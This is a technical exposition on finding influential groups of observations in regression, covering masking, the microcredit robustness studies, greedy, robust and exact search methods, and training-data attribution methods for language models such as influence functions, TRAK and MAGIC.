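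Both effects appear in the general formula for two observations. Let $f$ be a linear function of the coefficients, such as one coefficient or a prediction, and let $u_i$ be the rate at which $f$ changes with $y_i$. Write $h_{ij}$ for the cross-leverage $x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_j$, which came up earlier in connection with masking. Then

$$\Delta(\{i,j\}) = \frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)\bigl(\Delta(\{i\})+\Delta(\{j\})\bigr)+h_{ij}\,(u_ie_j+u_je_i)}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

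The $h_{ij}^2$ term in the denominator causes amplification. The last term in the numerator can have either sign, and it causes cancellation when it opposes the single effects. If the cross-leverage $h_{ij}$ is zero, both terms disappear and the single effects add up exactly.

Since $|h_{ij}|$ is at most $\sqrt{h_ih_j}$, two observations with low leverage can interact only weakly. But a large group contains many pairs, so these weak interactions can add up. Deleting all ten culprits has a hundred times the effect of deleting one, even though any two of them barely interact.

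### Fifteen households in a microcredit trial

Additive scores can nevertheless find small groups that decide a result. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) wanted to know whether dropping a small share of a study's data could reverse its conclusion. Trying every subset would take too long. With only 400 observations, dropping each possible set of four in turn would take over 33 years at one refit per second.

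One method computes an influence score for every observation, sorts the scores, and adds them up from the most extreme until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The scores can measure influence on a coefficient, to look for a change of sign, or on one end of its confidence interval, to look for a change in statistical significance. The method then removes the selected observations and refits once. The refit gives the true effect of leaving out that group, which is a lower bound on the largest effect possible for a group of that size.

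They applied this to a randomised trial in Mexico that tested whether access to microcredit (small loans) raises household business profits. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Giordano, Meager and Broderick, 2022), a set of slides on the same work, gives the sample size as 16,560. Profits are in dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Households dropped | Estimated effect on profit | Standard error |
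|---|---|---|
| None | −4.55 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| 15 | 7.03 | 2.55 |

On the full data, the estimate is negative but not statistically significant. Dropping one household makes it positive, and dropping 15, about 0.09% of the sample, makes it positive and significant. The standard error also more than halves, because the dropped households inflated the estimated variance, as outliers do in Thompson's test.

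Other studies are also sensitive to the removal of a few observations. Konrad and Kuschnig computed the most influential sets exactly for the microcredit trial and six other microcredit trials. Removing one observation flips the sign of the estimated effect in two of the seven, and removing 15 is enough to flip it in all of them. Broderick and colleagues also found that removing less than 1% of the data can flip the sign of some estimated health effects in a well-known study of Medicaid in Oregon. Removing 5% or even 10% of the data did not overturn other results they examined.

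A small set of observations can decide a result without containing gross outliers. Broderick and colleagues show that a large sample does not prevent this, because as the sample grows, the standard error shrinks to zero but the change from dropping a fixed share of the data does not. If the influence scores are normally distributed, with no unusual observations, dropping the most influential 1% of a sample of 16,560 would move the estimate by about 3.4 standard errors, enough to change the sign of many statistically significant results.

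### Where additive scores fail

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* tested several methods for finding at most 1% of the data whose removal changes the sign of a regression coefficient. The researchers knew that such a set existed in each dataset. A method failed if the coefficient kept its sign after they removed the selected points and refitted the regression.

They compared two additive methods. One ranks observations by influence score, as Broderick and colleagues do, and the other ranks them by exact single-deletion effect. They also tested a greedy version of each, which removes only the top observation before refitting and rescoring the rest. Three synthetic datasets each contain 1,000 ordinary points and a few outliers:

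- **One outlier.** The ordinary points follow a line with slope −1, and one outlier lies at $x=y=1{,}000{,}000$.
- **Simpson's paradox.** The ordinary points lie around $x=0$ and again have slope −1. Ten outliers lie around $x=25$, also with slope −1 among themselves but 40 units higher. The trend across the two groups is therefore positive, although the trend within each is negative.
- **Poor conditioning.** The ordinary points have almost the same $x$ value and only noise in $y$, so they hardly determine a slope by themselves. Ten outliers lie around $x=-1$ and $y=-9$.

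| | One outlier | Simpson's paradox | Poor conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on all the data | 1.00 | 0.52 | 7.40 |
| Slope without the outliers | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.05 |
| Points dropped by influence score | 1 ordinary | 8 outliers, 2 ordinary | 5 outliers, 5 ordinary |
| Slope after refitting | 1.00 | 0.28 | 5.38 |
| Points dropped by exact single effect | The outlier | 8 outliers, 2 ordinary | 7 outliers, 3 ordinary |
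| Slope after refitting | −1.00 | 0.28 | 5.38 |
| Points dropped by greedy influence score | 1 ordinary | All 10 outliers | All 10 outliers |
| Points dropped by greedy exact effect | The outlier | All 10 outliers | All 10 outliers |

(For the last two datasets, the paper's results tables give full-data slopes of 0.59 and 8.45, slightly different from the 0.52 and 7.40 in its text.)

Ranking by influence score failed on all three datasets, and ranking by exact single effect failed on the two with several outliers. In the Simpson's paradox data, both rankings found eight of the ten outliers, but the remaining two were enough to keep the slope positive. The fitted line runs close to the middle of the cluster, so an outlier on the lower side of the cluster can have a small or negative score while the others are present.

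Greedy deletion found all ten outliers in both datasets. When it used influence scores, it still failed on the single outlier, because its first step is the same as the additive method's. Greedy deletion with exact effects was the only method to pass every test on synthetic and real data, although the researchers could construct a cluster that made it fail. Two optimisation programs designed for regression each failed on at least one dataset.

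Additive methods also failed on real data. One dataset on gene activity in mouse brain cells has 65,539 observations. When the activity of one gene is regressed on that of another, removing 172 observations (0.26%) changes the coefficient from 0.536 to −0.003. The additive methods removed 656 observations and lowered it only to 0.355. In data on 340 house sales in Ames, Iowa, removing three houses with swimming pools turns the relationship between pool area and price from positive to negative. Removing the three houses with the highest influence scores left the coefficient positive.

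### Why an extreme outlier can have almost no influence score

The failure on a single outlier is surprising, because there is no other outlier to mask it. The researchers moved the outlier outwards along the line $y=x$ and recomputed the scores:

| Outlier's $x$ and $y$ | True effect of deleting it | Its influence score | Highest score among ordinary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
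| 100 | 1.85 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $5.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 2.03 | $2.0\times10^{-9}$ | $7.6\times10^{-9}$ |

When the outlier is at a distance of a million, deleting it changes the slope by 2, but its influence score is about a billion times smaller than that change. An ordinary point now ranks first by influence score.

As the outlier moves to a distance $\lambda$, the fitted line passes closer to it, and its residual shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The other factor in its influence score, which depends on its position, shrinks at the same rate because the outlier's own contribution to $X^\top X$ grows with $\lambda^2$. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* proves that the product of the two factors tends to zero as $1/\lambda^2$, whichever direction the outlier moves in, provided the other data still determine the coefficients.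 The exact deletion effect is this product divided by $1-h$, which tends to zero just as fast, so the exact effect stays large.

For the ranking to go wrong, some other observation must keep a higher score. The researchers prove that with two or more predictors the scores of other points can tend to a limit other than zero, and they give a three-point example with no intercept:

| | First predictor | Second predictor | Outcome |
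|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | $\lambda$ | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| Second point | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Third point | 5 | 6 | 3 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the outlier's influence score for the second coefficient tends to zero, while the second point's score tends to 0.018. Yet deleting the outlier changes that coefficient from about −0.31 to 0.5.

### Why exact single effects can fail as well

Using exact deletion effects solves the problem of one extreme outlier, but not of two. The paper's other proposition considers a line fitted through the origin with two outliers close together, at $(\lambda,\lambda)$ and $(\lambda,\lambda+c)$. The remaining points are arbitrary, except that at least one has a non-zero $x$. The sums over these remaining points are $A=\sum x_i^2$ and $B=\sum x_iy_i$, so the line fitted to them alone has slope $B/A$.

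As $\lambda$ grows, the outliers pull the fitted slope towards 1. Scores add up to zero over the whole dataset, so the two outliers' combined score tends to $A-B$, a fixed number. The set-deletion identity divides this score by the curvature that remains:

- When only one outlier goes, the other is still there, and the remaining curvature is $A+\lambda^2$. The sum of the two single effects is therefore close to $(A-B)/\lambda^2$, which tends to zero.
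- When both go, the remaining curvature is only $A$. The joint effect tends to $(A-B)/A = 1-B/A$.

For instance, if the remaining points have a slope of −1, removing both outliers changes the slope by 2, while the exact effects of removing each one alone add up to almost zero. The result holds for any fixed gap $c$ between the outliers, so they need not be identical.

### When additive scores are good enough

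The identity explains why adding up influence scores worked for the microcredit trial and failed in the synthetic examples. The microcredit regression has only an intercept and an indicator for whether a household was in the treatment group, so each household's leverage is one divided by the number of households in its group. If the two groups are about equal in size, that is roughly 1/8,000, and even 15 households have a total leverage of only about 0.002. Their extreme profits give them large residuals but do not raise their leverage. The influence score predicted that dropping the first household would raise the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40, and refitting gave 0.4.

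In the Simpson's paradox data, the ten outliers are only 1% of the points but supply over 95% of the variation in $x$. Additive scores can therefore fail even when the removed set is a small share of the data. Their accuracy depends on whether the remaining data determine the model about as well as the full data did. In every synthetic and real example with several outliers where the additive methods failed, the decisive points had very high leverage.

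Large-sample theory gives the same condition. Broderick and colleagues prove that their approximation becomes accurate as the removed share shrinks, if the model meets certain regularity conditions. Konrad and Kuschnig show that effects become additive to a first approximation if the size of the set stays fixed while the sample grows. Their result requires the average remaining curvature to stay stable whichever set of that size is removed. It does not cover a group that grows with the dataset, such as a fixed percentage of it.

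Refitting without the selected set is a useful check because a changed conclusion shows that the set matters, however crude the method that found it. But if the conclusion survives, removing another set of the same size might still overturn it. A large gap between the predicted and refitted values shows that the removed points were interacting, so other members of the same group may still be in the data. In the Simpson's paradox data, the influence scores predicted a slope of 0.46 after removal, and the refit gave 0.28. In the housing data, they predicted a coefficient of 68, and the refit gave 40. The values can also match closely when the method has missed an influential point. In the one-outlier example, the predicted and refitted slopes were both 0.999 because the method had removed a harmless point and left the outlier in place.

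## Finding influential groups in regression

Refitting without a suspected group shows how much the group matters, but the analyst has to find the group first. There are too many possible groups to try them all, so practical methods delete observations one at a time, build up from a core of sound observations, or look for observations with related effects. For one class of problems, an algorithm can find the best group exactly.

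### Greedy deletion

Greedy deletion is the simplest way to take account of masking:

1. Choose a quantity and a direction, such as lowering a slope.
2. Compute how far deleting each remaining observation would move the quantity in that direction.
3. Delete the observation with the largest effect and refit.
4. Repeat until the conclusion changes or the set reaches a size limit.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* notes that greedy deletion resembles iterative outlier procedures going back to a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. Rescoring after each deletion can reveal masked observations. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma, 2022) demonstrates this on 50 points that include two influential groups of three, where the more extreme group masks the other. A ranking from the full fit finds the three points in the more extreme group and then selects harmless ones, whereas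 greedy deletion finds all six influential points.

The difference can be large in real studies. In a microcredit trial in Ethiopia with 3,113 households, greedy deletion obtained a statistically significant estimate of the opposite sign by removing 13 households, while adding up single effects put the number needed at 117. Kuschnig and colleagues also re-examined a study of 170 countries, which found that rugged terrain has a different effect on income in Africa than elsewhere. Removing the Seychelles and Lesotho makes that difference statistically insignificant, removing five countries reverses its sign, and removing eleven makes the reversal significant. The additive method put the sign change at 20 removals and never reached a significant reversal, because the Seychelles masked several of the other countries.

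The number of refits grows only linearly with the size of the set. In least squares, each round takes little computation, because the deletion formula uses a single fit to calculate the effect of removing each point individually.

The choice of direction also matters in greedy deletion. In the earlier example with ten culprits, only the culprits raise the slope, so greedy deletion aimed at lowering it removes all ten, one after another. If it instead removed whichever point moved the slope most in either direction, it would start with the innocent point at $(5,0)$. Even when aimed at lowering the slope, it would stop immediately if the analyst set it to stop when the largest available reduction was small, because removing the first culprit lowers the slope by only 0.009. Pearson and Chandra Sekar found the same problem with repeated outlier tests.

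Greedy deletion also can't restore a point it has removed. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate this with a line fitted to five points, from which the analyst wants to remove the three that together raise the slope most. Greedy deletion removes point A first because it has the largest single effect. But the best set is the three leftmost points, which don't include A. Removing all three makes the line flat, though each has a smaller effect than A on its own. Greedy deletion can't find this set because every set it can reach after the first step contains A.

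The same problem occurs with the eight points used earlier to show amplification. The best pair to remove is the two points at $(3,4)$, which gives a slope of zero. But a point at $(1,6)$ has the largest single effect, so greedy deletion removes it first. It then removes one of the points at $(3,4)$ and ends with a slope of 0.429.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that, in its model of cancellation, greedy deletion finds the most influential pair if the single most influential observation belongs to it. The paper also proves that greedy deletion can fail on the first step in its model of amplification, which has clusters of identical points.

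### Starting from a clean core

Another approach starts with a small group of observations that are probably sound and gradually adds the others. The first group is hard to choose while the outliers are still in the data.

Least median of squares does this by looking for a fit that is close to about half the observations, however badly it misses the rest. With one predictor and an intercept, this means finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers about half the points. Atkinson and Riani (2006), in *Distribution Theory and Simulations for Tests of Outliers in Regression*, use the usual approximate method. They draw 1,000 random subsets of $p$ observations, just enough to determine the $p$ coefficients, and fit each subset exactly. For each fit, they sort the squared residuals of all $n$ observations from smallest to largest. They keep the subset with the smallest value in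 position $h$, where $h$ is $(n+p+1)/2$ rounded down.

This works only if some of the random subsets contain no outliers. If 40% of the data are outliers and there are four coefficients, about 13% of subsets contain none, so 1,000 draws are more than enough. With 20 coefficients, only about one subset in 27,000 contains none, and an analyst would need roughly 80,000 draws for a 95% chance of getting one. Peña and Yohai also object that the computation becomes prohibitive with many predictors.

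The forward search then adds the remaining observations:

1. Fit least squares to the current subset of $m$ observations.
2. Compute the residuals of all $n$ observations from this fit.
3. Test whether the nearest observation outside the subset is an outlier.
4. Take the $m+1$ observations with the smallest absolute residuals as the next subset, and repeat.

The test uses a deletion residual, calculated here from the subset's fit:

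$$r_i(m) = \frac{e_i(m)}{s(m)\sqrt{1+h_i(m)}}.$$

Here $e_i(m)$ is the residual of observation $i$ from the subset's fit, $s(m)$ is the subset's residual standard deviation, and $h_i(m)$ is the leverage of observation $i$ relative to the subset. The search tests the observation outside the subset with the smallest absolute value of $r_i(m)$. If that observation is an outlier, so are all the others outside the subset.

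Standard tables give the wrong cutoff for this test because the subset contains the observations that fit best, so $s(m)$ understates the true spread. Atkinson and Riani instead simulate data without outliers and record how large the statistic gets at each step. At a minute per search, 10,000 simulated searches would have taken a week, so they worked out approximations that need only simple normal samples.

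Repeated testing also causes false alarms. With 100 outlier-free observations and three coefficients, the statistic exceeds its 1% limit at least once during the second half of the search in about 20% of datasets, and its 5% limit in about 55%. A single crossing is therefore weak evidence of outliers, and the analyst has to look for a sustained rise.

Atkinson and Riani found such a group in data on 509 supermarket customers with loyalty cards. They modelled the amount each customer spent using number of visits, age and family size. Near the end of the search, the statistic rose well above its 99% limit. Most of the last 26 customers to enter had spent much less than their number of visits would suggest. But at the last step, with only one customer left out, the statistic was back within its limits, because the other unusual customers were already in the fit and masked the last one. A test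 that deleted one customer from the full data would therefore have missed the whole group.

The search can also replace sound observations with outliers once the first member of an outlying group enters, because that member pulls the fit towards the others, which may then enter together. This does no harm if the analyst has been watching the statistic, since the test could already have flagged the first outlier.

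All of this assumes that most of the data are sound. In the example with ten culprits, 76 of the 86 points lie on a flat line, and least median of squares finds that line exactly. With a hundred culprits, the same 76 points are a minority of 176. The method then fits the culprits' line, with a slope of 1, and makes the ordinary points look like outliers.

### Adding suspects back

Robust methods can flag too many observations even when the majority is sound. In 1990 Rousseeuw and van Zomeren proposed using least median of squares to find outliers and a robust distance to find leverage points. Fung (1993) objected in *Unmasking Outliers and Leverage Points* that these methods tend to declare too many observations extreme. Fung proposed setting the flagged observations aside as suspects, then checking them step by step with diagnostics for adding each one back to the reduced sample. Roberts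 and colleagues later included a confirmatory step in their method for deleting several cases.

The Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data show why such a check helps. Robust distances flag fourteen observations, ten bad and four good. With the ten bad observations removed, the F statistic for the four good ones was only 0.63, so they clearly belong with the rest. With the four good ones removed instead, Peña and Yohai report an F statistic of 3.86 for the ten bad ones, which would be significant at the 0.1% level for a group chosen in advance. That is still modest for ten gross outliers, because they enter together and pull the fit towards themselves. Adding suspects back one at a time avoids this, as long as the sample they return to is clean.

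### The influence matrix

Peña and Yohai wanted to find groups without a search through subsets. They start from the changes in all $n$ fitted values when one observation is deleted. For observation $i$, these changes form a vector $t_i$. Two observations that mask each other tend to pull the fit the same way, so their vectors point in similar directions. The influence matrix compares every pair:

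$$M_{ij} = \frac{t_i^\top t_j}{p\,s^2} = \frac{e_i\,e_j\,h_{ij}}{p\,s^2(1-h_i)(1-h_j)}.$$

The matrix's diagonal contains the ordinary Cook's distances. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two deletions move the fit in similar directions and negative if they move it in opposite directions.

The eigenvectors of this matrix summarise the pattern. Suppose the influential observations fall into separate groups, where deleting any member of a group moves the fit along the same line and deletions from different groups have unrelated effects. Each group then has its own eigenvector, with large weights on its members and zeros elsewhere. Members that move the fit in opposite directions have weights of opposite sign. Real data only approximate this, so the analyst picks out the observations with large positive or negative weights in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

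In the Belgian phone data, the first eigenvector gives negative weights to all six outliers, positive weights to the last four observations, and weights near zero to the first fourteen. This separates the outliers from the last four observations without deleting either group. The separation is less clear in the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data. The first eigenvector mainly picks out observation 14, which is a good observation. The second gives negative weights to the ten bad observations and positive weights to good observations 11, 12 and 13, but it also gives observation 14 a negative weight.

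The weights show which observations act together, and the analyst still has to work out which group is at fault. In the earlier swamping dataset, the outlier has a weight of 0.85 and the good point at the same $x$ value has −0.50. With a line through the origin, there is only one eigenvector to inspect, and its weights are the single-deletion effects on a different scale. For the example with ten culprits, this gives:

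- 0.25 for each culprit
- −0.58 for the ordinary point at $(5,0)$
- −0.02 for each of the other 75 points

The innocent point has the largest weight, but ten equal weights on the other side reveal the group. Deleting those ten points together would then show their effect.

The method needs only one regression and the eigenvectors of one matrix, but it approximates a group's effect by adding up the vectors $t_i$. Peña and Yohai justify this only for groups that are small relative to the dataset. For the ten culprits, the sum is a tenth of the true change, so the approximate joint Cook's distance is a hundredth of the true one. The matrix is therefore useful for choosing groups to test, but not for measuring their effects.

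### Random groups in high dimensions

Least squares has no unique solution when there are more predictors than observations, so none of the methods above applies directly. In 1977, Welsch and Kuh suggested removing random groups of observations to see whether a minority behaves differently from the rest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues used a similar idea to develop a method called MIP in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2017). MIP measures influence using the correlation between each predictor and the outcome, which is easy to compute with any number of predictors.

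To assess one observation, MIP draws many random subsets, each half the size of the dataset and without that observation. It adds the observation to each subset in turn and records the average squared change in the correlations. Two summaries of these changes serve different purposes:

- **The largest change** helps against masking. If at least one subset happens to contain few of the other influential observations, a masked observation stands out there.
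- **The smallest change** helps against swamping. An ordinary observation may look influential in a badly contaminated subset, but probably not in all of them.

MIP first uses the smallest change to remove the most obvious influential observations. It then uses the largest change to set aside any other suspicious observations. If at least half the data remain, they become the clean set; otherwise, the two steps repeat. Finally, MIP tests each excluded observation against the clean set, much as Fung's check does, and corrects for the number of tests.

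Zhao and colleagues compared MIP with an older method that uses the same correlations but deletes one observation at a time. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 predictors and 100 observations, ten of them influential. In the masking simulation, the ten were near-copies of one extreme observation. The contamination level below controls how far the ten differ from the rest.

| Simulation | Contamination level | Single deletion: influential points found | Single deletion: ordinary points flagged | MIP: influential points found | MIP: ordinary points flagged |
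|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 4 | 4% | 6.7% | 78% | 0.3% |
| Masking | 7 | 50% | 14.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Swamping | 4 | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Swamping | 7 | 100% | 50.2% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Swamping | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

In the worst swamping case, single deletion flagged every observation. The researchers also added ten near-copies of one observation to real data on gene activity. Single deletion and MIP both found all ten, but single deletion also flagged 58.5% of the ordinary observations, compared with 0.8% for MIP.

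These results used only 100 random subsets per observation. A random half of the data excludes all nine of the other influential observations about once in 840 draws, so most runs would not have included such a half. Subsets with only one or two influential observations were evidently good enough. Using 300 subsets raised the share found in the hardest masking case from 78% to 86%, but took three times as much computation.

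MIP's guarantees assume that the data are normally distributed and that fewer than half the observations are influential. Its measure of influence is also general, so MIP can flag an observation that changes many correlations without affecting the coefficient or prediction the analyst cares about.

### Exact search with Dinkelbach's method

Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to identify the most influential set of a given size without trying every set of that size. Their method relies on the set-deletion identity, under which removing a set $S$ changes the slope by $W(S)/G(S)$, the removed score divided by the remaining curvature. The numerator and denominator are each simple sums, although their ratio is not.

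Suppose we want to know whether any set of $k$ observations has an effect greater than some value $\eta$. That is the same as asking whether $W(S)-\eta\,G(S)$ can be positive. If $T$ is the total curvature of the full dataset, then

$$W(S)-\eta\,G(S) = \sum_{i\in S}(w_i+\eta\,c_i)-\eta\,T.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, each observation has its own score, $w_i+\eta c_i$, and the best set is the $k$ observations with the highest scores. Werner Dinkelbach published the general method for such ratios in 1967. It starts with $\eta=0$, selects the top $k$, computes the true effect of removing them, and uses that effect as the new $\eta$. When the selected set stops changing, no other set of that size has a larger effect.

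Here is the calculation for the eight points on which greedy deletion failed, with $k=2$:

| Round | $\eta$ | Score of each (3, 4) | Score of each (1, 6) | Score of each (1, −3) | Selected pair | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | −4 | Both at (1, 6) | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 7.09 | 5.45 | −3.55 | Both at (3, 4) | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 6 | −3 | Both at (3, 4) | 1.000 |

The first round uses the ordinary additive ranking by influence score. Later rounds rank observations with high curvature higher, because removing them increases the influence of the rest of the set. Each round selects the whole set again, so later rounds can replace a bad first choice.

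Konrad and Kuschnig checked the algorithm against a full search on datasets of up to 50 observations, removing up to three. It found the best set every time in more than 10,000 simulations of each design, while greedy deletion sometimes didn't. The algorithm selected 100,000 observations out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds, about as long as greedy deletion took to select 50 out of 10,000. It never needed more than six rounds in any of the standard timing tests.

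They also compared the two methods on the seven microcredit trials, for sets of every size. In the trial from Mongolia, with 961 households, greedy deletion raised the estimated effect of microcredit nearly as much as the exact method did, though it often chose different households. When the aim was to lower the estimate, the best set changed abruptly at one size and no longer contained the previous best set. Greedy deletion could not make that switch, and the gap between its result and the best possible one widened as the sets grew. In the other six trials it usually came close to the largest possible effect, though not always with the right households. It may therefore be good enough for judging how fragile a result is, but less reliable for identifying the observations responsible.

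The algorithm is guaranteed to be exact only when the target has this ratio form. A single slope through the origin has this form, and so does a prediction from it. If the regression has other predictors, the algorithm first subtracts the parts of the outcome and the main predictor that they explain, and it doesn't update these adjustments as it removes observations. An intercept counts as another predictor. For the four points used earlier to show cancellation, the algorithm would remove $(-1,-6)$ and $(3,4)$ and report an effect of 0.8. Refitting the line, including its intercept, gives an effect of 0.5 for removing that pair and 4 for removing $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$. The discrepancy is usually small when the removed set is a small part of a large sample, because the averages hardly change. For nonlinear models, Konrad and Kuschnig say the method may need an approximation or a different optimisation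 step.

Every dataset has a most influential set, so finding it doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig derive how large a maximum influence to expect from sampling variation alone, so an analyst can test whether an observed value is excessive.

### Cheap refits or a sound majority

Outside the special case of a ratio, finding groups requires either a model that can be refit many times with little compute or a majority of the data that the analyst can trust. Language models don't meet the first condition, because each refit is a fine-tuning run. Paulo and colleagues removed 1,180 documents from the career-advice dataset in one step. Removing that many greedily would take 1,180 fine-tuning runs in sequence, and more if runs were repeated to average out noise.

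Starting from a clean core would need far fewer runs, but every document in that dataset gives bad advice. A method that used the majority as its standard would treat the bad advice as normal and flag the documents least like it. Robust methods are better suited to finding a few poisoned documents in a large, otherwise sound dataset, if the analyst can compute a useful measure of how well each document fits the rest.

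## How the influence of one document is estimated in a language model

Measuring every leave-one-out effect exactly takes one training run per document. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour and a half on one graphics processor (GPU). Leaving out each example in turn would take 1.7 years on that GPU, or more than eight years with five runs per example to average out noise. Pretraining uses far more documents and far longer runs, so exact measurement is not feasible there.

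Researchers instead train the model once, or a few times, and calculate how it would respond to a small change in each document's weight.

### Influence functions with approximate curvature

In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied the influence function, which had mainly been used in statistics, to modern machine-learning models. The main obstacle to computing it for a large model is the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries.

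Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible for language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC:

1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring curvature between layers.
2. Within a layer, assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with the gradients at the outputs. Two small matrices, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do, can then stand in for one huge matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 281 trillion entries to 34 million.
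3. Re-estimate the eigenvalues of the combined matrix from the data, and add a constant to each before inverting. Without this constant, called damping, directions that the training data barely constrain would produce enormous scores.

The method needs the trained parameters, the gradient of the behaviour and the gradient of each document's loss. The score estimates the local response described earlier. Grosse and colleagues checked it against that response rather than full retraining.

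The method fits the curvature once, but it then needs a gradient for every document, which still takes a lot of computation. EK-FAC needed too much memory for the 8-billion-parameter model in *DATE-LM*, so the benchmark has EK-FAC results only for smaller models. Gradient similarity takes less computation because it leaves out the Hessian and directly compares a document's gradient with that of the behaviour. Even so, scoring the candidate data for a billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on eight GPUs, while the short training run that followed took 1.5 hours.

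### TRAK: a regression on gradients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduced the neural network to a kind of regression, where leave-one-out formulas already exist. Their method has five steps:

1. Approximate the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. Each example's gradient then does the job of the predictors $x_i$ in a regression.
2. Multiply every gradient by a random matrix, which makes it much shorter but roughly preserves the inner products between gradients.
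3. Apply a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets the smallest ones to exactly zero.

For one model, the score of example $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the output under study and of the training example, the rows of $\Phi$ are the gradients of all the examples, and $p_i$ is the trained model's probability for the example's correct answer. The estimate has the same form as the influence function for a least-squares prediction, $x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_ie_i$, with $1-p_i$ in place of the residual $e_i$. The full leave-one-out formula also has a denominator like $1-h_i$, but Park and colleagues dropped it because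 it made little difference in their tests.

The residual, $1-p_i$, is one possible source of masking. If many training documents contain the same answer, the model learns to give that answer a probability close to one. The residual then approaches zero for all of these documents, and so do their influence scores.

Step 4 offers some protection, and Park and colleagues included the random subsets partly to handle duplicates. If each subset is half of the data, a document's only near-copy is missing from about half of the models. With nine near-copies, a random half leaves out all nine only about once in 512 draws. Step 5 weakens this protection because it relies on the assumption that each output depends on only a few training examples, so a hundred documents with small but real effects could all score exactly zero.

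TRAK requires training several models and computing one gradient per document for each model. An older method, datamodels, fits its scores to the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data, which can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. In Park and colleagues' tests, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

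Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed TRAK's errors mathematically. They found that the linear approximation and the random projection can both distort the ranking substantially, but that examples with large effects stay separated from examples with small ones. These are leave-one-out effects, and a masked document has a small one, so TRAK can rank it among the unimportant documents even when the theory holds.

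### Differentiating through training

The influence function treats the final parameters as the best fit to the data and ignores how training reached them. Unrolling instead follows a change in one document's weight through every training update. Give document $m$ the weight $1+\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=-1$ removes it. For ordinary gradient descent on small batches, differentiating one update gives

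$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\varepsilon} = (I-\eta_kH_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\varepsilon} \;-\; \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_m,\theta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size, $H_k$ the Hessian of the batch's average loss, and $\delta_k$ the number of times the document appears in the batch. The last term is the push that the document gives to the parameters at that step. The first term carries earlier pushes forward, and later updates can shrink them.

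Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step, which is too much to store for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a less demanding version called SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. It divides training into segments, treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each segment, and approximates the curvature with EK-FAC. In their experiments, SOURCE needed only six saved checkpoints and predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages.

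*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. Its algorithm works backwards from the final behaviour through the updates, recomputing earlier states instead of storing them all. One backward pass scores every training document and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Each behaviour needs its own pass, but Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that a single pass can also handle a weighted sum of many outputs. The objective that Paulo and colleagues built from judge-weighted completions is such a sum, so it would need only one pass.

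MAGIC requires fixing the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so its scores describe one particular model. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so engineers have to modify them first. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports doing this for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

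### All the other documents are still present

| Method | What goes in | What the score estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final parameters, approximate curvature, document gradients | Local response to a change in one document's weight | Fitting the curvature, then one gradient per document |
| TRAK | Several models trained on random subsets, shortened gradients | Leave-one-out effect in a linear approximation, averaged over models | Training the models, then one gradient per document for each |
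| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with curvature and gradients for each segment | Response to a change in weight during training | Similar calculations for every segment |
| MAGIC | The whole training run, with all randomness fixed | Exact derivative for that run | Three to five training runs per behaviour |

Every method in the table changes the weight of one document and keeps the other weights fixed. The influence function, SOURCE and MAGIC therefore score a group as the sum of its members' scores, which Chen and colleagues write out for MAGIC. TRAK trains each of its models on only part of the data, but that part will usually still contain some near-copies of most documents in a large group.

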